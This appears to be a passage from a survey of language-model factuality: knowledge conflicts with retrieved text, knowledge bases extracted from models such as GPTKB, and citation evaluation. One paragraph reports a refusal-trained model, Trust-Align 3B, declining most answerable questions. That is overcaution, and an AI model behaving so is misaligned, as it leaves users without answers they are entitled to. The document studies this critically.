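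The document made a Llama model wrong on 30% of these questions and a Qwen model wrong on 37%, even without instructions to trust it. With instructions to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. The four open models in the main comparison followed up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time, so they could use a document but were poor at judging whether it still applied.

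These figures describe what happens after a system retrieves an outdated document, not how often it retrieves one. But they show that looking something up can make an answer worse. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) similarly found that systems given outdated or conflicting text could do worse than models given no text.

Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document for 50 questions and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked, so the document was sometimes still valid on that date. The models' answers changed little. Once the researchers also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

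Large models can apply an expiry date if a document has one, but old documents often lack one because their authors could not know when the guidance would change, so somebody has to add it later. A re-ranker that favoured recent documents reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could make it favour outdated documents.

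### When training and passage disagree

Earlier researchers worried more about readers that ignored the passage. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer in the passage with something else. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. A model that relies on the passage should answer Taiwan, but the model they tested still answered Germany.

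They summarised such results with the memorisation ratio,

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of replies that give the original answer and $p_s$ the share that give the substitute. If a model gives the original answer 20 times in 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%.

The models were versions of T5, trained to answer questions when given a retrieved passage. Those trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and those trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, up to 75%. The ratio also rose with model size. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, it was below 15% for the smallest model (60 million parameters) and at least 50% for the largest (11 billion).

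Altering passages also sometimes led the model to misread them. One passage contained a nonsensical figure for the number of farmers in the United States, and the model gave the number of agricultural workers instead.

Training was part of the cause. The less often the training passages contained the answer, the more the models later ignored the passages they retrieved. Longpre and colleagues therefore added altered passages to the training data. This cut the ratio from 27.1% to 1.9% on new questions with familiar answers, and raised accuracy on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers from 32.9% to 40.0%. A follow-up, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), found that models relied little on memorised answers when they received many passages.

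Recent models more often make the opposite mistake of repeating a false statement from the prompt. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, showed five models a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, and then asked about the same fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. These rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation.

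In these conversations, Claude adopted the false answer less often for well-known subjects, at 71.7% for the best-known third and 95.3% for the least-known third. Directly instructing the model to use its own knowledge made a much larger difference, cutting the rate to 7.6% for Claude and 6.1% for GPT-5.5 in a smaller test. Without a passage, the five models had answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases the false sentence had no correct answer to replace.

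Parametric knowledge still interferes when a passage is implausible. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models passages that contradicted their parametric knowledge, some plausibly and some absurdly. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that matched its parametric knowledge.

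When told instead to ignore the passage, GPT-5.2 was 89.2% accurate with a matching passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible contradiction. The models in Jeripity Venkata's study followed a false sentence almost every time when told to use only the document, but most of those sentences were believable and none was as strange as the dance party.

A model should not automatically prefer either the retrieved passage or what it learned in training, because the passage may be outdated and facts may have changed since training. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that the strongest sign a model would resist a passage was that the fact was changeable or disputed, even though retrieval is most useful for changeable facts.

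### Training a model without the facts

A drastic way to prevent such conflicts is to have the model learn fewer facts in pretraining. *Knowledgeless Language Models* replaced most names in the pretraining text with labels such as PERSON184, but left numbers and dates in place. The model can still learn how sentences state a birthplace, but not where a particular person was born. When someone asks a question, the system replaces the names in the question and the retrieved passages with labels, then restores the real names in the answer.

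The table compares two models with 1.7 billion parameters, both trained on 10 billion tokens and supplied with passages from Wikipedia. FEVER tests how well a model checks claims against evidence.

| Test | Score, ordinary model | Score, knowledgeless model | Declined, ordinary model | Declined, knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 | 11% | 19% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 | 10% | 17% |
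| FEVER | 79.6 | 84.2 | 13% | 20% |

The relative gains on the two question sets are 26% and 20%. The paper describes gains of 20% to 25% across all the tests, but the gain on FEVER is about 6%. The knowledgeless models' confidence also better predicted whether their answers were right.

In another experiment, the models could choose whether to search. On Natural Questions, the share of unsupported answers was 21.5% for the ordinary model and 13.2% for the knowledgeless one. The ordinary model searched for 41% of the questions and the knowledgeless model for 56%. The knowledgeless model skipped the search for the other 44%, although it had almost no facts to answer from.

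The main drawback is the near-total loss of closed-book recall. If the search fails, a knowledgeless model has little else to answer from, and if the search returns an outdated passage, the model has little basis for rejecting it. A milder version may be a better compromise. Continuing an ordinary model's training on anonymised text lowered closed-book accuracy only from 34.1% to 28.5%, and produced about three-quarters of the reading improvement that full anonymisation did. The reading averages in this comparison do not match the scores given elsewhere in the paper, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact fraction.

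The researchers tested models with at most 3 billion parameters, trained on at most 20 billion tokens of text, and they further trained every model on each test's training questions. They acknowledge that the effect may differ with trillions of tokens.

### Training a model to recognise what it knows

Other researchers leave the facts in and train the model to act on what it does and does not know. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, asked a model each training question six times. They counted the question as known if at least one answer was right. They then measured how far the answers disagreed, using semantic entropy,

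$$SE=-\sum_{c} p(c)\log p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the total probability of the answers with meaning $c$. If all six answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If half the probability is on Florence and half on Rome, it is about 0.69. Dong and colleagues call the model "honest" on a question if the entropy is 0, which gives four categories: known or unknown, and honest or not.

One method adds a written description of the category to each question and trains the model with rewards that depend on both the category and whether the answer is right. For new questions, a separate model predicts the category. Another model then revises the answer using three passages from Wikipedia.

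Dong and colleagues report precision, the share of known questions that the model answers correctly, and truthfulness, the share of all questions on which it either answers a known question correctly or declines an unknown one. With Llama3-8B, FAITH averaged 74.3% precision and 45.7% truthfulness on three question sets. UAlign, an earlier method that gives the model its uncertainty as numbers, averaged 70.7% and 43.7%, and ordinary fine-tuning averaged 61.5% and 38.2%.

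The improvement seems to come from better answers to known questions rather than from declining unknown ones. On TriviaQA, the truthfulness score is 72.1% of the precision score for FAITH, FAITH without retrieval and UAlign, as expected if about 72% of the questions were known and the models almost never declined the rest.

The design may explain this. In the initial stage of training, the target is always the right answer, even when the model does not know it. The categories also count a model as "honest" if it gives the same wrong answer six times, just as they do if it declines six times.

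FAITH also needs at least two model runs per question, and its revision step sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Of the revisions that changed whether a TriviaQA answer was right, 87% corrected a wrong answer. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the revision step lowered the scores of Mistral-7B, the other model tested.

Some methods teach models to decline, but the models then decline too many answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a model fine-tuned to refuse when the documents do not support an answer. With one search, it correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. However, Trust-Align 3B attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Gemma 4 31B, a much larger general-purpose model that had helped check the test's questions, declined 83.3% of the unanswerable questions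 and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones.

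## False facts in knowledge base population

A person who gets a doubtful answer from a chatbot can ask a follow-up question or look elsewhere. If a program instead adds the answer to a knowledge base as a triple, other programs, such as search engines, question-answering systems and chatbots, will read it, often without anyone seeing it. One false triple can therefore produce many false answers.

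A triple also leaves out context that might expose a mistake. A chatbot naming the representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district might add that its information could be out of date, but a triple has no room for a caveat. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) found the triple (Ohio's 7th congressional district, current representative, William McKinley) in a knowledge base researchers had extracted from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. McKinley, a former US president, died in 1901.

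### The LM-KBC challenge

Fill-in-the-blank tests such as LAMA make models look better at populating knowledge bases than they are, because the tests use facts already in Wikidata. To extend a knowledge base, a model has to supply missing facts and almost always be right. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2023) examined BERT with a target of 90% precision, where nine in ten proposed triples are true. BERT did considerably worse than LAMA had suggested, but did well on a few relations, such as a person's native language.

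The LM-KBC challenge, which started in 2022, is closer to the real task. Each question gives a subject and a relation, and the system must return every correct object. Some questions have several answers and some have none, according to *Prompting as Probing* (2022), which describes a GPT-3 system built for the first contest. The 2023 contest covered 21 relations and had two tracks, according to *LLM2KB* (2023). One track was for models with under a billion parameters and no supplied text, and the other allowed any model and any text.

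The score combines precision and recall with the formula that Wei, Yang and colleagues used for long answers, except that recall here is the share of all correct objects that the system returned. For example, Germany borders nine countries, so a system that lists eight of them plus Italy has a precision and a recall of 8/9 and scores 0.89.

The contest's successor, the AKBC Shared Task 2026, is entirely closed-book, limits systems to 32 billion parameters and forbids further training. *REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) describes an entry that used a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and scored 0.62, compared with 0.30 for the organisers' example system, which used a smaller model. The entry scored 0.95 on countries' land borders, 0.53 on the city where a person died and 0.23 on the capacity of venues. The model often confused a venue with a larger one of the same name in the same city.

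Some questions have no answer, such as which countries share a land border with New Zealand or in which city a living person died. Bui and colleagues had the model first consider whether an answer existed. When they removed this step, the score on their development questions fell from 0.65 to 0.57 because the model made up answers. The step returns an empty list both when no answer exists and when the model has too little information, so a program reading the result can't tell whether a person is alive or her place of death is unknown.

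### How GPTKB extracts facts from a model

The LM-KBC organisers choose the subjects and relations. GPTKB, a project at TU Dresden and partner universities, lets the model choose them and tries to write down everything it can state. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. Start with one entity. All three large versions began with Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined linked documents in 1945.
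2. Ask the model for everything it knows about the entity, as triples. The prompt suggests 50 or more facts for a very popular subject and perhaps 5 or 10 for an obscure one, and asks for an empty list if the model doesn't know the subject.
3. Have the model pick out the objects that are named things, such as MIT, rather than dates, numbers or phrases.
4. Put the new names in a queue and ask about each in turn. The first version reached MIT in one step from Bush, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.
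5. Merge different names for the same entity, relation or class.
6. Check a random sample of the triples against the web.

Using language models to populate knowledge bases is attractive because it is cheap. Hu and colleagues estimated that each true triple in the first version cost about $0.0001, while an earlier study had put the cost in manually built knowledge bases at $2 to $6.

A process that turns a model's answers into new questions can lead the model to make things up. The first version asked about 5.8 million names. The model often abstained, giving no facts for half of them, but it also produced runs of made-up fictional characters, such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI". *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) tested such a process on narrow subjects, such as ancient Babylon, and showed that it can end. Repeated runs produced similar numbers of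 facts but often worded them differently. Changing the language or the model affected the results more than changing the starting entity, which made little difference.

Step 5 can turn true statements into false ones. The first two versions merged relations with similar names after extraction. Ghosh and colleagues found a triple in version 1.5 that gave "tt0078588" as the "method" of the television series *Connections*. That is the series' ID in the film database IMDb, and a bad merge probably produced the faulty relation.

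The earlier versions also used names as identifiers, so the city of Munich and the 2005 film *Munich* shared an entry. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) fixed much of this in GPTKB 2.0 by giving every entity a number and a one-sentence description. When a name appears in a triple, the system retrieves up to five similar entries, and a model uses the triple and the descriptions to decide whether the name refers to one of those entries. This reduced about 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities.

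In samples of 100 each, 98 merges of identical names and 91 merges of different names were correct. In one of the errors, GPT-5.1 had named Eleonora Gonzaga, the mother of a sixteenth-century Duke of Urbino, as an influence on her son, but the system attached the triple to a Holy Roman Empress of the same name who lived a century later.

### Three versions and their precision

In the table, a "true" triple has direct support on the web and a "plausible" one is consistent with what the checker found there. The figures for version 1.5 come from *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025).

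| Version | Model | Triples | Checked by | True | Plausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (November 2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | Language model, 1,000 triples | 31% | 61% | 7% |
| 1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | Language model, 1,000 triples | 75.5% | 5.0% | 19.5% |
| 1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | People, 100 triples | 75% | not given | 14% |
| 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1 | 38 million | People, 200 triples | 94.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
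| 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1 | 38 million | Language model, 1,000 triples | 92.8% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

Checkers also marked about 1% of triples as implausible in the first version and in version 2.0. In version 1.5, some triples were impossible to judge because part of the triple made no sense.

Better models explain only part of the rise from 31% to 94.5%, because the method, the size and the checking also changed. Hu and colleagues applied the first method to about 20,000 entities with each of three models and, using the web, confirmed 38% of the triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o. The number of triples a model produces also matters. In a pilot for version 2.0, GPT-5.1 produced a median of 47 triples per entity, 83.5% of them true, while the much weaker GPT-5-nano produced a median of 8, 86.5% of them true.

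A change in the checking probably explains much of the apparent improvement from version 1.5 to 2.0. For 2.0, the checkers saw a description of the subject as well as the triple. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB 2.0*, a paper on the project's website, report that without the description, the share of triples judged true fell from 92.8% to 80.0% and the share judged false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%. The descriptions resolve real ambiguities, such as which John Martin a triple is about. But the model that generated the triples also wrote the descriptions, so, as the researchers acknowledge, they may also have swayed the checkers.

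The 7.7% figure matches the average of the results from three checkers, which the main paper on 2.0 reports separately. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could choose their own web searches, judged 1.7% and 1.4% of the triples false. Llama 4 Scout, which had to use fixed searches, judged 19.9% false and 79.9% true. Its method is the closest to the automatic check of version 1.5, which found 19.5% false and 75.5% true. The two versions therefore appear similar in accuracy when measured in similar ways.

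The manual checks are better evidence of progress, since the share of false triples fell from 14% in 1.5 to 2% in 2.0. However, only the people who checked 2.0 had descriptions. One researcher checked the 2.0 sample, and a second, who checked half of it, judged 90% of the triples in that half true.

*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by using the same prompt and checker for every model. It tests 20 models with the GPTKB prompt on 10,000 entities from Wikipedia. Commercial models gave the best results, though several open ones came close. Making models use a standard set of relations raised precision substantially but reduced the number of facts they covered. Prompts meant to trade precision for wider coverage had a limited effect.

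In a test of the checker itself, it accepted 91.5% of triples taken from Wikipedia and 2.2% of triples with the object swapped for a wrong one. A model that made no mistakes might therefore score only a little above 90%.

### What false triples do to queries

At an error rate of 19.5%, version 1.5 contains about 19.5 million false triples, or 14 million by the manual check. At 2%, version 2.0 contains about 0.77 million. The second estimate is based on four false triples in a sample of 200, so the real number could plausibly be from 0.2 to 1.9 million. Part of the drop is due to version 2.0's smaller size. At version 1.5's error rate, its 38 million triples would include about 7.5 million false ones.

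Programs often combine triples, and every extra triple is another chance of an error. Version 1.5 names Lim Nang Seng as the designer of the Merlion statue in Singapore. To find the country where the statue's designer was born, a program needs that triple, a second for his birthplace and a third for the country the birthplace is in. If errors are independent, the chance that all three triples are true is

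$$0.755^3\approx 0.43 \;\text{ in version 1.5},\qquad 0.945^3\approx 0.84 \;\text{ in version 2.0}.$$

Counting plausible triples as true raises these figures to 52% and 91%. Errors are probably not independent, since they tend to cluster on entities that are obscure or confused with others. Queries about well-known subjects should therefore do better than the formula predicts, and queries about obscure ones worse.

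A search for something rare can also return a much higher share of errors than the store contains overall. Suppose a store lists birthplaces for a million people, and 2% of the birthplaces are wrong. Of those people, 100 were born in one small town, and one in every thousand wrong birthplaces is that town. A search for people born there returns 98 right names and 20 wrong ones, so 17% of the results are false.

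A knowledge base overcounts when it has several entries for one thing. The Eurozone has 21 members, but a query for them in GPTKB 2.0 returns 30 entries, some of them governments listed separately from their countries. GPTKB 2.0 identifies entities by number. If it used names instead, as earlier versions did, the query would return 365 entries. A person would probably notice either mistake, but a program that divides a budget by the number of members would use the wrong count.

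The stored answer can also depend on how a program asks. Marriage is mutual, but Ghosh and colleagues found that version 1.5 recorded both directions for only 16% of its spouse triples. When they asked GPT-4.1 for the missing half of 100 one-sided marriages, it gave the right spouse 9% of the time, gave no answer 13% of the time, and made someone up in the other cases. Filling gaps by asking the same model again would therefore have added more false triples than true ones.

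Most of the errors would be hard to spot. Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 triples from version 1.5 that they could not verify. In 32, a real subject had a wrong object, usually something related to the right one, as with McKinley and Ohio. Nine had an obscure, ambiguous or nonexistent subject, and nine had a dubious relation. A program can reject a birth date in the relation "capital of", but it needs another source to reject the wrong Ohio politician.

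### LLMpedia and the claims nobody can decide

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, used a similar method to produce encyclopedia articles instead of triples. Each model first wrote an article about Vannevar Bush, then articles about the subjects it had linked to, and so on. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and a DeepSeek model and Llama 3.3 70B wrote about 120,000 each. Only 7.3% of the subjects they covered appeared in all three collections.

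To check an article, another model extracted up to ten claims from it, searched for the subject's name, and compared the claims with the evidence it found. It marked each claim as supported, refuted or undecidable. Under its instructions, evidence that a school was founded in 1850 refutes the claim that it opened in 1920, but if the evidence gives no founding year, the claim is undecidable.

Wikipedia covered 567 of 1,000 randomly chosen subjects from GPT-5-mini's collection. It supported 68.4% of the claims about those subjects, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecidable. The table shows how these results changed with the number of links between the article and the starting subject.

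| Links from Vannevar Bush | Articles checked | Supported | Refuted | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 6 | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

Saeed and Razniewski argue that the undecidable claims mostly reflect gaps in Wikipedia rather than invention by the model, because the share of refuted claims stays at 2% or below at every distance. More evidence settles some of the undecidable claims. For an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four claims and left six undecidable, and a search of selected websites supported five of those six.

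The low refuted share is weaker evidence than it looks, because invented details about an obscure subject would produce the same result. Wikipedia can refute a false founding year only if it gives the right one, and its articles on obscure schools may give none. Moving to less well-known subjects would therefore increase the undecidable share whether the model was recalling facts or making them up.

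For subjects missing from Wikipedia, other websites supported 57.6% of the claims and refuted 0.6%. The claims these sites settled don't resolve the question either, because the facts that good websites cover are also the ones most likely to be in the model's training data.

Other research suggests that models invented some of the undecidable claims. Models answer questions less accurately when few training documents contain the answer, and they often describe things that do not exist. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a shorter paper about the project's website, is more cautious than the main paper. It describes the undecidable claims as either obscure knowledge or "plausible hallucination", and warns that even the subject of an article may not exist.

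The share of true claims about the subjects Wikipedia covers could therefore be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If half the undecidable claims are inventions, it is about 84%. People could narrow the range by checking a sample in archives, local newspapers and specialist books. Asking the model about made-up subjects could also narrow it. Giordano and Razniewski include 100 invented subjects in their test, such as the "Valdora Strait", for which a model should return no triples.

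The result also depends on how a checker searches. Ghosh and colleagues found that GPTKB 1.5 was not significantly less accurate further from the starting entity, even though fewer of the entities at that distance were in Wikidata. Their checker searched the web for the subject and object together, which is more likely to find a page about the exact claim than a search for the subject alone.

### References in Wikidata and GPTKB

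Hu and colleagues acknowledge that GPTKB 2.0 attaches no references to its triples and so provides no evidence that a fact deserves trust. A reader who doubts a triple has to search for evidence from scratch. The GPTKB website shows where each triple came from within the project, including the chain of entities that led to it and the candidates the system considered when it matched a name. This helps explain a bad merge, but it can't show whether GPT-5.1's original claim was right.

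Wikidata's editors can cite sources for each statement, such as a book or a web page with the date they read it. Under the project's guidelines, most statements should have a source, with exceptions for matters such as common knowledge. Editors can also add start and end dates, so an entry for McKinley's time in Congress would not present him as a current member. If claims conflict, editors can record them side by side with the source for each.

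Despite the guidelines, many Wikidata statements have no reference, and others only name the edition of Wikipedia that an editor or program copied them from. A reference can also fail to support its statement. But editors can check a doubtful Wikidata statement against its source if it has a reference, and programs can ignore statements without one, neither of which is possible with GPTKB 2.0.

References would also make updating easier, because an editor could find the statements that cite a source when that source changes. The facts in GPTKB 2.0 date from GPT-5.1's training. Updating them means either repeating the whole process with a newer model, which took 70 days and about $7,000 for 2.0, or building a separate system to find outdated triples.

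References could be added afterwards, though Hu and colleagues expect this to be difficult for millions of triples. It would also repeat a problem from the Deloitte report, where the references may have been added after the statements they were meant to support. A program that looks only for pages that agree with a triple will sometimes find one even when the triple is false. A useful search would also have to look for contradictions, and remove triples for which it finds no support.

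In a sample of 1,000 entities from GPTKB 2.0, 36.8% were missing from Wikidata. These entities are the main reason to want such a knowledge base, but they are also less reliable. People could not verify the existence of 4.6% of them, compared with 2.0% of entities overall. GPTKB may be most useful as a list of candidates for Wikidata's editors, who would find a source for each fact before adding it.

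### Model-written facts as training text

In *GPTKB Studio*, Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) released a website that lets anyone build such a knowledge base from almost any model, on any topic and in many languages. They present it as a tool for inspecting models' beliefs, including false ones, and do not guarantee that the triples are correct. In one example, GPT-6-Luna placed the wings of San Francisco's Transamerica Pyramid near its base, when they are near the top. The site also merges duplicate entities, and in a sample of 61 merges into existing entities, 78% were correct. A more cautious setting makes fewer wrong merges but leaves more duplicates.

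Once such collections are online, developers may gather them as training text for new models. LLMpedia's roughly one million articles are ordinary web pages with a licence that lets anyone reuse them, and GPTKB is free to download. Both projects warn about errors, but a program that copies individual facts may not copy the warning. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia generated by xAI's models, is also public. Saeed and Razniewski checked 1,000 of its articles on heavily edited Wikipedia subjects and found that Wikipedia refuted 1.8% of the claims, compared with 0.8% for LLMpedia's articles on the same subjects.

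Model-written text has entered Wikipedia, which most developers use for training. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, set detectors to flag only 1% of articles written before ChatGPT. The detectors flagged more than 5% of English articles created in August 2024. Some developers also deliberately train models on model-written text. Cosmopedia, which the company Hugging Face released in 2024, consists of some 30 million textbook passages, stories and blog posts that a Mistral model wrote for training other models.

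Experiments show that training on model output can damage models, but they have mostly measured the quality of text rather than the truth of facts. Shumailov and colleagues, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), trained a small model on Wikipedia text, then trained each of several later models on the previous one's output. Rare content disappeared first, and the later models produced nonsense. Keeping 10% of the original text in each round made the decline much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), found that the decline stopped if each generation's output was added to the original text instead of replacing it, which is closer to what happens on the web.

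Neither study followed a false fact from one model into the next. A false triple on one page would probably have little effect, since small models needed hundreds of exposures to learn an invented fact reliably. The risk is greater if many sites copy the triple. The checkers described above would also accept it then, because they accept a triple when they find web pages that support it.

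## Citing documents retrieved for an answer

It may take an expert to judge whether a model is right about a drug dose or a point of law, but if the model cites a page, a reader can usually check whether the page contains the claim just by reading it. The citation also shows where the claim comes from, so the reader can give a date from a national archive more weight than the same date from an anonymous forum post.

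Citing a page works only if the page exists and supports the statement. A model that writes references from what it learned in training can invent them, as happened to the lawyers in *Mata*. A system that searches for documents can link to pages it has found, so the main concern is whether each page supports the sentence that cites it.

### What counts as support

The usual standard, "attributable to identified sources", comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A set of passages *P* supports a statement *s* if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

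In one example, a chatbot tells a user that George Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user asks how old he was then, and it replies, "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check those words alone, because they don't identify the person or the date. The checker therefore first rewrites them as a full statement, that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released. A Wikipedia paragraph supports this by giving his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release date as November 1968, although the reader has to work out the age.

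The standard allows simple reasoning of this kind, which makes some cases hard to judge. A passage that gives the lengths of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, but only for someone who knows that those films make up the trilogy. The source must support everything in the statement, so a statement with even one unsupported detail fails.

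Rashkin and colleagues leave truth and source quality to other tests, so even a true statement fails theirs if the cited page doesn't support it.

### Attributed question answering

Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) turned this standard into a task in *Attributed Question Answering*. The system must answer each question and cite one passage from a fixed collection. Its score is the share of questions for which most human raters judge that the passage supports the answer.

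The team tested several designs on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, using Wikipedia paragraphs as the collection. Five raters judged each answer. The table shows the best system of each type.

| Design | Answer matched the answer key | Passage supported the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve passages, then write the answer | 41.1% | 65.5% |
| Write the answer, then search for a passage | 49.5% | 55.6% |
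| Have the model write the answer and name a Wikipedia page from memory | 50.1% | 46.0% |

The retrieval system matched the answer key least often, but its answers were best supported by the passages it cited. The mismatch was partly due to the key, since some of its answers were out of date and some questions had several valid answers. The retrieval system also used a model with 3 billion parameters, while the other two systems used one with 540 billion, which could recall more facts but had trouble finding passages to support them.

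Human rating is expensive, so Bohnet and colleagues also tried an automatic checker, a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. Its scores for whole systems had a correlation of 0.96 with the human scores, but agreement on single answers was much lower. Such a checker can therefore rank systems fairly well but is much less reliable for checking a particular citation.

### Retrieving first, then writing

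In the best system in that comparison, a search returned 50 passages, a re-ranker put the most promising one at the top, and a reader model wrote the answer from that passage alone. The system then cited that passage, so it needed no separate step to choose a source.

Giving the reader model all 50 passages raised the share of answers that matched the answer key to 53.3%. But when the system cited only the top passage, the share of answers supported by that citation fell to 51.0%, presumably because the answer often came from one of the other 49. Choosing which passage to cite is harder for longer answers, because different sentences may draw on different passages.

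A cited answer can be false for the same reasons as any other open-book answer, such as an outdated passage or a misreading of a good one. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article, describes a false answer from AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. In response to a question about when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but said there was no record of his induction.

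The reader model may also add details from its parametric knowledge. These may be true, but the citation at the end of the sentence makes them appear to come from the passage.

### Writing first, then searching and revising

The opposite order lets any model write the text and adds the evidence afterwards. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built a system that does this in five steps:

1. A model reads the finished text and writes questions covering each part that needs checking.
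2. The system searches Google for each question, splits the top five pages into snippets of four sentences, and keeps the most relevant snippet.
3. A model decides whether the text and the snippet give the same answer to the question.
4. If they disagree, a model edits the text to match the snippet, changing as little as possible.
5. The system attaches up to five snippets as evidence.

One worked example the researchers gave the model concerns the nasal cycle, in which airflow switches between the nostrils. In the original text, the switch happens about every 45 minutes during sleep. A search finds an article snippet giving a general average of about two hours, and the corrected text reads, "When you sleep, you switch about every 2 hours." The snippet doesn't mention sleep, so the edit removed a contradiction but left a statement that the snippet only partly supports.

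Errors can survive at other steps too. If the model writes no question about a claim, the system doesn't check it. If the search finds nothing relevant, a false claim can stay, because the system edits only when it detects a disagreement. Gao, Dai and colleagues also write that attribution "does not entail correctness". If the web page is wrong, the edit can replace a true statement with a false one.

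The search can favour a false answer, as it can when references are added to triples afterwards. In Bohnet and colleagues' version of this design, the search query contained both the question and the model's answer, and the system chose the highest-ranked passage that contained the answer. Suppose a model wrongly gives Rome as the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti. A search for Conti and Rome may turn up a passage about a visit there, and the system would cite that passage instead of a page that gives Florence.

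### Generating the text and its citations together

A model can also write citations as it writes its answer. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a test of this design. The model receives a question, numbered 100-word passages and two worked examples, and must put the numbers of the relevant passages after each statement. Bing Chat and Perplexity already presented their answers in a similar form.

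An early 2023 version of ChatGPT answered a set of ambiguous factual questions, using five passages supplied with each one. An automatic checker found that the citations fully supported 73.6% of its statements. When the same model answered without passages and the system looked for citations afterwards, the figure was 26.7%. The share of correct short answers that the responses included was only slightly lower with the second method, at 38.3% compared with 40.4%.

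The figure rose from 73.6% to 84.8% when the model wrote four answers and the checker kept the one with the best citations. The same checker also scored the answers, which inflates the gain, but human raters saw an improvement too.

The model can still attach the wrong citation number, or cite a passage that covers the subject but doesn't support the claim. It can also write something it learned in training and then cite a passage that looks related. On one set of questions that call for longer explanations, about half of the best models' answers were not fully supported by the passages they cited.

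### Citation recall and citation precision

Two measures separate missing support from bad citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define citation recall as the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision as the share of citations that support their statement:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{statements with full support}}{\text{statements about the world}},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{T_{fs}+T_{ps}}{N}.$$

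*N* is the number of citations, and $T_{fs}$ is the number that fully support their statement. $T_{ps}$ is the number that support part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. If these were not counted, a system would score lower for combining two sources.

Here is an invented answer about the Tarnwick Bridge, scored by these rules.

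| Sentence | Pages cited | Contents of the pages | Full support | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Tarnwick Bridge opened in 1934. | A | A gives 1934 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It is 212 metres long and has two lanes. | B, C | B gives only the length, C only the lanes | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Ada Holt designed it and the town's railway station. | D | D names Holt as the bridge's designer but omits the station | No | 0 of 1 |
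| It is the oldest bridge in the county. | None | – | No | – |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations count, so precision is 75%. Liu, Zhang and Liang combine recall and precision with the formula Wei, Yang and colleagues used for long answers, which gives 0.6.

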